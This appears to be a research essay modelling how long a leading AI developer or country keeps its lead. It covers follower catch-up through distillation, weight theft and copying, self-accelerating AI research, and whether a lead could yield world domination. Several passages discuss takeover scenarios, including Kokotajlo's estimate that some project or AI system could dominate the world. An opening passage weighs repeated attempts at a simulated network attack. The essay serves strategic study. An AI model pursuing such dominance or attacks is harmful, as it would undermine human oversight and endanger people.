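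More attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10 percent and the attempts are independent, nine attempts give it a 61 percent chance of at least one success. For an attacker who needs to get in only once and doesn't mind if failed attempts are detected, Kimi K3's lag on this task would almost disappear.

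Low prices can also hide how much computing a model needs. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 estimates that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion. He also finds that Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently, so it may need more computing to reach the same answer. Customers who pay Moonshot's prices may not notice, but the difference would matter to a country with fewer and older chips that tried to run millions of copies. It could run fewer of them than a rival whose models had the same test scores.

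## How followers catch up

The third premise of the argument for a short lead is that the follower does not catch up early. The lags measured so far are for followers behind a leader that keeps advancing, and they don't show how quickly a follower could catch up. Followers have a large advantage because reproducing a capability costs much less than reaching it first.

### Cheaper for everyone, better for the richest

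In 2017, training a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to cheaper hardware and better algorithms, and combine the two in one function:

p = f(i),

where i is a developer's spending on training compute and p is the performance of the resulting model. When f improves, a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the **access effect**. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the **performance effect**, and the richest developer benefits from that too.

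They illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. To put invented numbers on their example, suppose the three spend $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million, and that a dollar goes ten times as far after each period of progress. Performance is the number of zeros in the amount each would have needed to spend in period 0 to get the same result. A new ability, "Capability X", requires a performance of 10.

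| Period | Large investor | Company | Individual | All three, with a ceiling of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 9, 8, 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 10, 9, 7 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 11, 10, 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 11, 11, 9 |
| 4 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 11, 11, 10 |
| 5 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 11, 11, 11 |

The large investor gets Capability X in period 1, the company in period 2 and the individual in period 4. But the investor stays one point ahead of the company throughout, because the progress that gave the company Capability X also raised the investor to 11 points.

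A performance ceiling removes this lead, as the last column shows. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra spending now improves them almost not at all. A ceiling can also be practical, as when an application recognises only a fixed set of spoken commands and doesn't become more useful when its model gets better at rare words. A leader can therefore lose its advantage in one task and keep it in another.

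The basic model holds every budget constant, but the largest developers have raised theirs fastest. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. At the rates given earlier, a frontier developer's effective compute grows 15x a year, which is 5x from training compute multiplied by 3x from better methods. A developer that never raises its budget gains 3x from methods and 1.49x from cheaper chips, which multiply to about 4.5x a year. Even if it started level with the leader, it would fall more than five months further behind each year.

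A country with much less compute can stay close if it concentrates what it has. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumed America had five times China's compute, but noted that both countries divided their chips among many companies. It put OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. If China, with 15 percent, pooled 10 percentage points in one national project, that project would have at least as much compute as OpenAI.

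### How fast the cost of matching a model falls

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives estimates of about 3x or 4x for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates a far higher gain for followers, 16x to 60x a year for models released from 2023 to 2025.

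The researcher picked a score on the Artificial Analysis index, found each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The slope shows how fast the compute needed for that score fell. Repeating this for a range of scores gave a median reduction of 16x a year, or a halving every 2.9 months. An average using the researcher's own weights gave about 60x a year, or a halving every two months.

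The individual slopes run from 2x a year to almost 30,000x. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* said this spread suggested the method was unreliable. The commenter also said that the developers of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made later models look efficient by comparison. The researcher left both models out and still got a median of 16x and an average of 44x. The commenter withdrew that objection but still expected the figures to be too high, because newer models are more closely tuned to benchmarks and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use.

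The researcher and the commenter ended up fairly close. The researcher's overall estimate for the following year was 20x, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x. The commenter agreed that 3x was too low, and their forecast for one score implied a 13-fold fall. Some of the spread probably comes from the choice of scores. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early models can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, which makes better methods look unimportant. With a hard threshold, better methods seem to explain nearly all the gain.

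Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because a follower has help that the first developer lacked. It knows that the result is possible, it may know roughly how the leader got there, and it can train on the outputs of a model that already has the ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most progress in software may come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, training on a leading model's outputs could matter a great deal. But a follower can't pass the leader this way, since nobody has yet produced the outputs it would need to copy.

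The table shows how long a follower would need to match today's leading model if its own compute stayed constant.

| Follower's compute | At 3x a year | At 6x | At 16x | At 60x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| A tenth | 25 months | 15 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| A hundredth | 50 months | 31 months | 20 months | 13 months |

The AI Futures Project's figures put DeepSeek's compute at between a tenth and a fifth of OpenAI's. If algorithmic efficiency improves 16x a year, a follower with that much compute would need 7 to 10 months to catch up, not far from the six or seven months that the best measurements suggest for China. This doesn't favor the 16x rate over 3x, because a follower whose compute also grew 5x a year would need the same 7 to 10 months at 3x.

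### How knowledge reaches followers

Developers used to publish most of what they learned. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that efficiency improvements were now spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Academics still publish, and China leads in AI papers and citations, according to Stanford's AI Index as reported by the technology news site MeriTalk. So papers probably also carry a good deal of knowledge from China to the United States.

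The evidence on staff is indirect. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports, from the same Stanford study, that far fewer technical experts now move to the United States. That may help Chinese companies keep good researchers, but it doesn't show how much those researchers know about American methods. Interconnects attributes much of the success of Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, to its close ties with Tsinghua University. Researchers from Tsinghua would make Z.ai a stronger competitor even if they learned nothing from American companies.

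Followers gain the most at once when a developer releases a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. When Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, anyone could use the model without paying to train it. Developers can also improve on a released model. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving the base model of GLM-5.2 much more **post-training**, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. GLM-5.2's weights are public, so a rival with enough compute could try something similar. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, so American companies can now copy Chinese work this way too.

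People disagree most about distillation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* asserts that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms Americans discovered. Interconnects doubts that distillation is the main factor. Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's gains to more compute, more varied tasks and more **environments**, the simulated settings where a model is trained with reinforcement learning. A developer can't get environments, or the systems to run them at scale, by copying another model's answers.

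A follower may be able to buy the training environments that leaders use. Interconnects has heard from many sources that American data companies sell to Chinese developers, and these sales could include such environments, but it is unsure how large the trade is. It also mentions a recent paper that found simple ways to extract the reasoning of leading models, which Chinese companies could exploit at scale. Neither side of the debate over distillation has measured how much it contributes. I think Chinese developers could owe a lot to American research even if Interconnects is right about distillation, because they can also use American algorithms and training environments.

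Theft would be the fastest way to catch up. A state that stole a model's parameters would have the leader's capability that day, though it would still need chips to run the model. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against determined governments, and that China could therefore get superhuman AI right after they build it. This warning is about the future and isn't evidence that theft explains how close China is now.

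### How long a leader could stop

All of these channels except theft and a rival's own talent supply less once the leader stops producing anything new. Gan represents this with one equation. The follower moves at speed a + δG, where a is its own research, G is the gap and δ is the share of the gap that it closes by copying each month. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed:

dG/dt = −a − δG.

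The solution, with G₀ as the gap at the halt, is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time from the first section, T = ln(1 + δG₀/a)/δ. Before the halt, a follower that was keeping pace had a lag of G₀/(a + δG₀). Let u = δG₀/a, the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own. Then

T/lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u.

When a follower copies nothing, this ratio is 1, so a six-month lag takes six months to close. For a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9. Copying then supplies u/(1 + u), or 80 percent, of the follower's progress. Gan's full model, in which research accelerates, gives the 81 percent cited earlier. The share would be 58 percent if the true catch-up time were nine months, and 94 percent if it were 18 months.

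Both inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project. In its post, the group estimates that the American lead is "about 4-8 months" and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The post gives no calculation for either figure, and the group says it spent less than a week on the proposals. The group reasons that China would need that long because so much of its progress is borrowed. Gan derives the 80 percent from the one-year estimate, so the 80 percent can't count as evidence that the group is right about borrowing.

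Gan's main case implies that the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. This can be roughly checked against compute. In his model, pace rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would run at 13 percent of its pace. DeepSeek has 10 to 20 percent of OpenAI's compute, which would produce 32 to 45 percent of the leader's pace. Gan calculated catch-up times for several followers, all six months behind.

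| Follower's own research, compared with the leader's | Share of progress from copying | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% (half the leader's compute) | None | 6.0 months |
| 100% (equal compute) | None | 4.4 months |

A follower like DeepSeek would fall between the second and fourth rows and catch up in roughly seven to nine months. This estimate is crude too, since it relies on old compute shares and assumes the two companies' researchers are equally good. But it suggests that 12 months may overstate how much time a leader would have if it paused. A follower with equal compute that could also copy the leader would catch up sooner than the 4.4 months in the last row.

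A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it moves at a pace of ν, the gap drifts towards

G* = (ν − a)/δ.

As long as ν is at least a, the follower never overtakes the leader. In Gan's main case, the leader could keep its lead by using only 0.86 percent of its compute for research. If the follower were as strong as the DeepSeek comparison suggests, the leader would need to use 5 to 10 percent.

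In the example from the first section, the leader gains a point a month, the gap is six points, a is 0.2 and δ is 0.133. If the leader slows to half a point a month, the gap falls towards 2.25 points and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to about 7. The calendar lag first rises from 6 months to more than 7, because the follower has less to copy and also slows down, before falling towards 4.5. For more than half a year, someone who watched only the lag would conclude that slowing down had extended the lead.

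### What chip controls and defences against copying can do

Chip controls mainly reduce the follower's own research, while defences against distillation and theft reduce δ. The table shows the effect of each measure on the same example, with the leader at full speed.

| Change | Catch-up time straight after the change | Lag in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 months | 6 months |
| Follower's own research halved | 16.5 months | 6.75 months |
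| Copying rate halved | 16.5 months | 12 months |

Halving the follower's own research and halving its copying rate give the leader the same extra time if the leader stops at once. If the leader continues, halving the follower's research barely changes the lag, because the follower makes up most of the loss by copying more as the gap widens. Halving the copying rate eventually doubles the lag, though slowly. The lag would be 8 months after six months and 9.3 months after a year.

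Catch-up time increases less in Gan's full model. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it from 12 to 13.5 months, and halving the copying rate raises it to 14.9. He doesn't model what either measure would cost or whether a government could achieve it.

Little evidence exists yet of what such measures achieved in 2026. Anthropic argues that American policy should avoid making it easier for China to catch up, but it competes with the developers it wants to restrain. The clearest sign that chip shortages had an effect is the report that Z.ai delayed its releases. Even so, Z.ai produced GLM-5.3, which beat the best public American models on some benchmarks with only about 750 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3 has. The only evidence on defences against distillation is the projection by Tom's Hardware.

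An unchanged lag at the end of 2026 wouldn't be conclusive. In the example, even a policy that halved copying in the middle of the year would have added only two months to the lag by December, and existing measurements disagree by at least that much.

### Does the lag stay fixed?

Dividing G* by the leader's pace gives the lag at which a follower settles:

lag = (1 − a/ν)/δ.

A follower speeds up when it falls further behind than this, because it has more to copy, and slows down when it gets closer. If both countries' own research doubles in speed, the gap doubles but the lag stays at six months. As long as copying continues at the same rate, the lag can't settle above 1/δ, or 7.5 months in the example, even if the follower does almost no research of its own. Copying would explain why China's lag has stayed around seven months since 2023 although progress has sped up. But the lag would also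 stay constant if the follower's compute simply grew as fast as the leader's.

The lag would shrink if copying sped up along with research. If δ doubled too, the lag would settle at three months, which is the effect Kokotajlo described. AI systems that read papers and reproduce methods could speed up copying in this way. The lag would also shrink on any task where the leader reaches a performance ceiling.

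The lag can grow a great deal only if copying becomes harder. Gan's equation probably understates how much chip controls could contribute to this, because it leaves out the compute that copying requires. A follower that distils a model still has to train its own, and one that buys environments needs chips to run them. A severe enough chip shortage would reduce δ as well as a.

For a projection one or two years ahead, I would assume a constant lag of six or seven months and let the capability gap change with the pace of progress. That assumption fails as soon as the leader slows down or stops, so a government or company planning a pause should use the catch-up time instead and, based on the evidence about compute, plan for it to be less than a year.

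## When AI speeds up AI research

If AI begins to do the research that improves AI, a follower can stay six months behind and still fall much further behind in ability. The leader would get better AI first, use it to speed up its research, and pull away before the follower reached the same point. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term **intelligence explosion** for an acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less. They warn that a state could use such an explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

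Most of the debate is about software, meaning the algorithms, data and code behind AI. A developer can use better software almost immediately, while new chips and data centers take years.

### The research-feedback model

The standard model of research comes from the economist Charles Jones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

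dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. If extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. The parameter β measures how much harder further improvements become as A rises. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g = c × L^λ × A^(−β).

With human researchers, g stays constant only if research labour, L, grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. The ratio λ/β is r, the **returns to research effort**. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time research labour doubles.

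Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A and

g ∝ A^(λ − β).

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, which means r is greater than 1. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, progress slows.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Extending this second series gives infinite progress after eight months, though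 physical limits would stop progress before then.

The table adds a follower that goes through the same process but starts six months later.

| Papers needed for each doubling | r | Leader's advantage at month 6 | Leader's advantage later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as many as the last | 0.63 | 4x | 2x at month 12 |
| Twice as many | 1 | 8x | 8x at month 12 |
| One and a half times as many | 1.7 | 16x | 128x at month 7 |

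At first, a six-month lead is worth a lot in all three cases, because the leader has full automation and the follower doesn't. Whether the lead then becomes more or less valuable depends on r.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson collect estimates for several fields, mostly from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers.

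| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical conditions | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure, which is the roughest, comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition because it is closest to frontier AI. They raise their estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out much of the gain from post-training and from entirely new abilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more compute every year, and compute would not grow in an explosion on fixed hardware. That range includes both slowing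 and explosive progress.

Chan and colleagues cite a later study by Ho and Whitfill with central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. With a constant r above 1, the pace follows a hyperbola, so a follower six months behind would be moving at 2.5 times today's pace when the leader reached ten times.

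These estimates are uncertain partly because the growth of algorithmic efficiency is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under steady growth, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose effort triples every year, roughly in line with the growth of staff and chips at leading developers. If efficiency also triples every year, r is 1. If it grows tenfold, as one recent estimate for the whole development process suggests, r is ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1. Developers also don't publish how much compute they spend on running AI researchers, so outsiders can't measure the growth in effort accurately.

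### Can extra researchers make up for scarce compute?

The main objection to a software-driven explosion is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. A million AI researchers would achieve little if they spent most of their time waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs.

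How serious this is depends on the **elasticity of substitution**, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. A common formula for research output, with equal weight on labour L and experimental compute E, is

R = (½ L^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ E^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

If L and E both start at 1 and labour increases 100-fold, research output rises 30-fold when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, output nearly doubles, and no further increase in labour would take it past 2. As σ approaches zero, the gain from extra labour also approaches zero.

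In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on AI developers to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so scarce chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion. In an alternative model, which accounts for the increasing compute needed for frontier-scale experiments, σ is about zero. The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers have to test ideas at full scale. They also warn that their measures of compute and wages are limited.

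Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think that small experiments could be enough. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI systems doing research could also design better experiments, catch bugs before running them, and stop each run as soon as the result was clear. But these methods work only if results at small scale predict results at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale, so researchers limited to small runs might have underrated one of the field's most important advances.

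Eth and Davidson raise a related problem themselves. Growing compute may have given past researchers new easy discoveries at each scale. With a fixed stock of chips, those discoveries would run out, and r could fall well below its historical value when the argument depends on it staying high.

Other parts of the research process could also hold progress back:

- **Training time.** A frontier training run can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train three times as fast and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model.
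- **Work only people can do.** If people still need a tenth of the original time for their part of a project, even instant AI can make the project only ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains that make AI cheaper to run from gains that let it take over more of this human work. In the example, cutting the human part to a twentieth would double the maximum speed, while cheaper copies of the same AI would not raise it at all. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments.
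- **Uneven progress.** Suppose two processes each use half the compute in training, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce temporary growth spurts.

On the present evidence, compute seems the most likely of these to prevent an explosion. Developers can work around long training runs and keep people on the hardest tasks, but they can't test an idea at frontier scale without frontier-scale hardware. A compute bottleneck would also favor a leader with more chips than its rivals, even if it kept all of them from accelerating very far.

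### A six-month lag on Gan's takeoff path

Gan gives a worked example of an accelerating lead. His capability index is 0 when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Compute doubles every six months, and for the same compute, AI at the top of the range makes research ten times as fast as AI at the bottom does. The leader covers the whole range in 18 months, taking about 15 months to get halfway and about three for the rest.

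Gan's formula gives the position of a follower that takes the same path six months later. The follower starts slightly below zero because it has not yet automated machine-learning engineering.

| Months since the leader started | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

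The lag is six months throughout, but the gap grows from 6 to 71 percent of the range. A follower only one month behind would still end up a quarter of the range behind. The index has no natural unit, so the final gap is easier to understand as a difference in research speed. At the end, the leader's AI makes research ten times as productive as it was at the start, while the AI of a follower six months behind makes it about twice as productive.

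*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes both the 18 months and the tenfold gain in research productivity. It takes the 18 months from the AI Futures Project, describing the figure as the group's estimate for a full-speed takeoff. The group's published forecasts for this period have medians from 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

Changing the assumptions in Gan's formula shows which ones matter most for a six-month lag.

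| Assumptions | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main case | 6% | 71% |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months | 2% | 60% |
| AI doesn't speed up research | 16% | 45% |
| AI doesn't speed up research and compute stays constant | 33% | 33% |

Doubling the length of the takeoff reduces the final gap only a little, because most of the progress still comes near the end. The assumption that AI speeds up research matters more. Without that speedup, growing compute would still almost triple the gap between the start and the end. Gan's path therefore requires compute to keep doubling every six months, but it doesn't require a software-only explosion.

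### Evidence from 2026

AI developers use AI for much more of their research than they did a year ago. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff moving from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August.

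OpenAI's spending changed in a similar way. The median researcher there used almost no paid agent time in February and about $600 worth a day by late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

These figures measure how much developers use AI, not how much faster it makes them. If AI did 26 percent of the existing work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger if AI also helps people with their own tasks, or smaller if they spend time checking its work.

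METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is more direct evidence of acceleration. But it doesn't establish a sustained doubling of the pace, and more compute or staff could explain some of the increase.

Cunningham of METR and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. While people still do part of the research, r alone can't answer this, so they multiply it by how strongly better AI raises research effort and by how strongly more efficient software improves AI. If the product exceeds 1, progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips. In their calibration, this requires each extra ECI point to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From the productivity gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents arrived.

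The feedback is about 60 percent as strong as it would need to be for acceleration to sustain itself. In the same model, if the feedback stayed at this strength, progress would eventually be 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as it would be from growth in people and compute alone. A six-month lead would be worth more than before, but its value would stop rising once the pace of progress settled. Cunningham and colleagues call the estimate rough and think the return has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

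Results are less impressive when AI is tested on what it can discover by itself. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. It estimated that each further 1 percent improvement took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. According to The Decoder, METR then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. The same budget would pay for only about a 4 percent improvement by people, so the test could not have shown a dramatic speedup unless AI was far cheaper than people.

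*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it speeds up the harvest until they are bare. Then people have to pick the rest, or someone has to build a taller robot.

Results on harder research also suggest that research is not yet fully automated. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Models also designed poor evaluations in METR's November tests, and Naam found that task horizons inside OpenAI grew slowly.

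The evidence fits a real speedup that is not yet self-sustaining. Gan's path starts only when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, so its three-month final sprint does not apply to a lead in 2026. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. If those are right, a six-month lead should be worth considerably more then than it is now.

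### What would keep the gap from growing

On Gan's path, the follower does research with its own models, but in practice it may be able to rent the leader's. A follower six months behind on the same path has half the leader's compute, so its research runs at about 71 percent of the leader's speed when both use the same AI. The table applies this to Gan's main case and assumes no copying of methods.

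| AI that the follower uses for research | Follower's level when the leader reaches 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Its own models | 0.29 | 71% |
| The leader's models, six weeks late | 0.48 | 52% |
| The leader's models, as soon as they exist | 0.65 | 35% |

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its launch. Selling access after the same delay would reduce the final gap by about a quarter, and sharing access immediately would halve it. If the follower had equal compute as well as immediate access, it would stay only 6 percent of the range behind.

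The leader can prevent this by keeping its best models for its own researchers. A pause in releases, such as the one Anthropic announced in November, could have the same effect if internal research continued. Safety measures that delay public access might then widen the gap between developers.

Publishing research would narrow a lead more than selling access would. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), no developer can get ahead if all of them publish their findings immediately. Real developers publish late and keep some work private. Ordinary copying narrows the lead much less than full publication in the model. If the follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, as in Gan's model of two countries, it still ends about 65 percent of the range behind, because the leader progresses too fast in the last few months for copying at that rate to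 keep up.

Faster copying, perhaps with the help of AI, would change this result. Growing compute also makes it easier to start late. The leader had to use half of its compute at the time, but a follower with as much compute as the leader could repeat the same path six months later with a quarter of its own.

A wider gap also doesn't necessarily give the leader more time. In Gan's full-speed race between two countries, the gap grows more than tenfold, but the follower's catch-up time starts at 12 months and falls as low as 9.9 months. By then the follower has better AI and more compute than it started with, so it can close a larger gap in about the same time.

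Even a follower that gets no help reaches the same acceleration six months after the leader. On Gan's path, from about month 17 to month 21, the gap is more than half the range, and the follower reaches the top of the range in month 24. If AI stopped improving at that level, the leader would have a very large advantage for about four months. If AI kept improving quickly past that level, the advantage could last much longer.

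## Whether a capability gap becomes a strategic advantage

A leader with much better AI for four months, as on Gan's path, would still have to use it to gain a strategic advantage. The fourth premise of the argument for a short lead is that the leader could do something its rival could neither match nor prevent. Some people go further and expect a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as superiority large enough to achieve complete world domination.

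*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by pimpale, offers a more practical test. The leader must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly be willing to do so. A disease that killed 99 percent of humanity might pass this test for a terrorist group but not for a democracy.

### Thirty years compressed into months

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that if a 30-year lead could have brought domination in the industrial era, 0.3 to 3 years might be enough once AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster. The leader would have to keep its lead for several years by hoarding its ideas, but no project would need a sudden leap ahead. He concluded there was at least a 30 percent chance that some project or AI system would be able to dominate the world, whether or not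 it chose to.

To support the 30-year figure, Kokotajlo used the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, guessed that Germany in 1939 was 400 points stronger than Poland, and also 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He pointed out that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and that a fighter plane would easily defeat one built 30 years earlier.

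He thought hoarding could work because research would speed up far more than spying, since spies would still have to infiltrate human organisations. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. He also thought investors or a government could support a project for about five years while it kept its best technology to itself.

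Partway through Kokotajlo's scenario, the lead narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. The correct range is 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would match a 30-year lead in the industrial era only if progress were at least 60 times faster than it was then.

### How much progress the leader must make itself

Kokotajlo later withdrew the claim about hoarding, because a fixed stock of secret ideas amounts to a shorter lead when everyone's research speeds up. How much of its lead the leader keeps depends on how much of the progress it makes itself.

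Suppose a project is three years ahead when the pace of research rises tenfold. Its existing secrets are now worth only 0.3 years. From then on it discovers a share s of its new ideas itself and hoards them, while its rival uses all the public ideas and discovers nothing. After t years the lead is

0.3 + s × t years.

After three years, a project that makes 10 percent of its progress itself is 0.6 years ahead. It would have to make 90 percent itself to be three years ahead, the lead Kokotajlo thought necessary at this pace.

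The correction matters less if progress is 100 times faster for three years. The required lead is then only 0.3 years, and a project that makes 9 percent of its own progress reaches it. But rivals have secrets too, and if the rival makes 7 percent of its own progress, the leader ends up only about a month ahead. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough lead.

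### Rivals that are almost as strong

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) doubts that a small lead would leave rivals helpless. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that gives its owner almost as much military power. By the time the leader has the better system, its rivals will have the slightly worse one. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* reconstructs the rest of the argument, which is that the rivals can fight back fairly effectively and will soon reach the leader's present level.

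Estimating a short lead's value from compute and capability trends works if military power rises smoothly with AI ability, but fails if some task becomes possible only above a threshold that the leader alone has crossed. Issawiki raises a similar doubt, that fully general AI might be much better than the narrower systems before it.

Christiano also rejects the idea that a project could win by keeping its technology to itself. In reply to Kokotajlo, he pointed out that companies sell the use of their inventions and spend the money on chips and other companies' inventions. A project that refused to sell anything would have less of both and fall behind those that traded. Companies can often sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works. Google, for example, sells the benefits of its search algorithms without publishing them.

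Kokotajlo answered that this is true in the long run but that a few years of outside funding might be enough. A government could also tax the companies that trade and spend the money on a secret project. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead of others and win a war easily, and that this would happen sooner if progress sped up. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about companies, which start out much smaller.

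Christiano compared the size of a leading project with that of the rest of the world in an online reading group, KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). A project with a budget of $1 billion that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. At 10,000 times, it would produce the equivalent of $10 trillion, about an eighth of world output at the time. He thought a company that became so rich was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize everyone else's. He allowed one exception, in which a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent because its kind of research suddenly became the most important thing in the economy.

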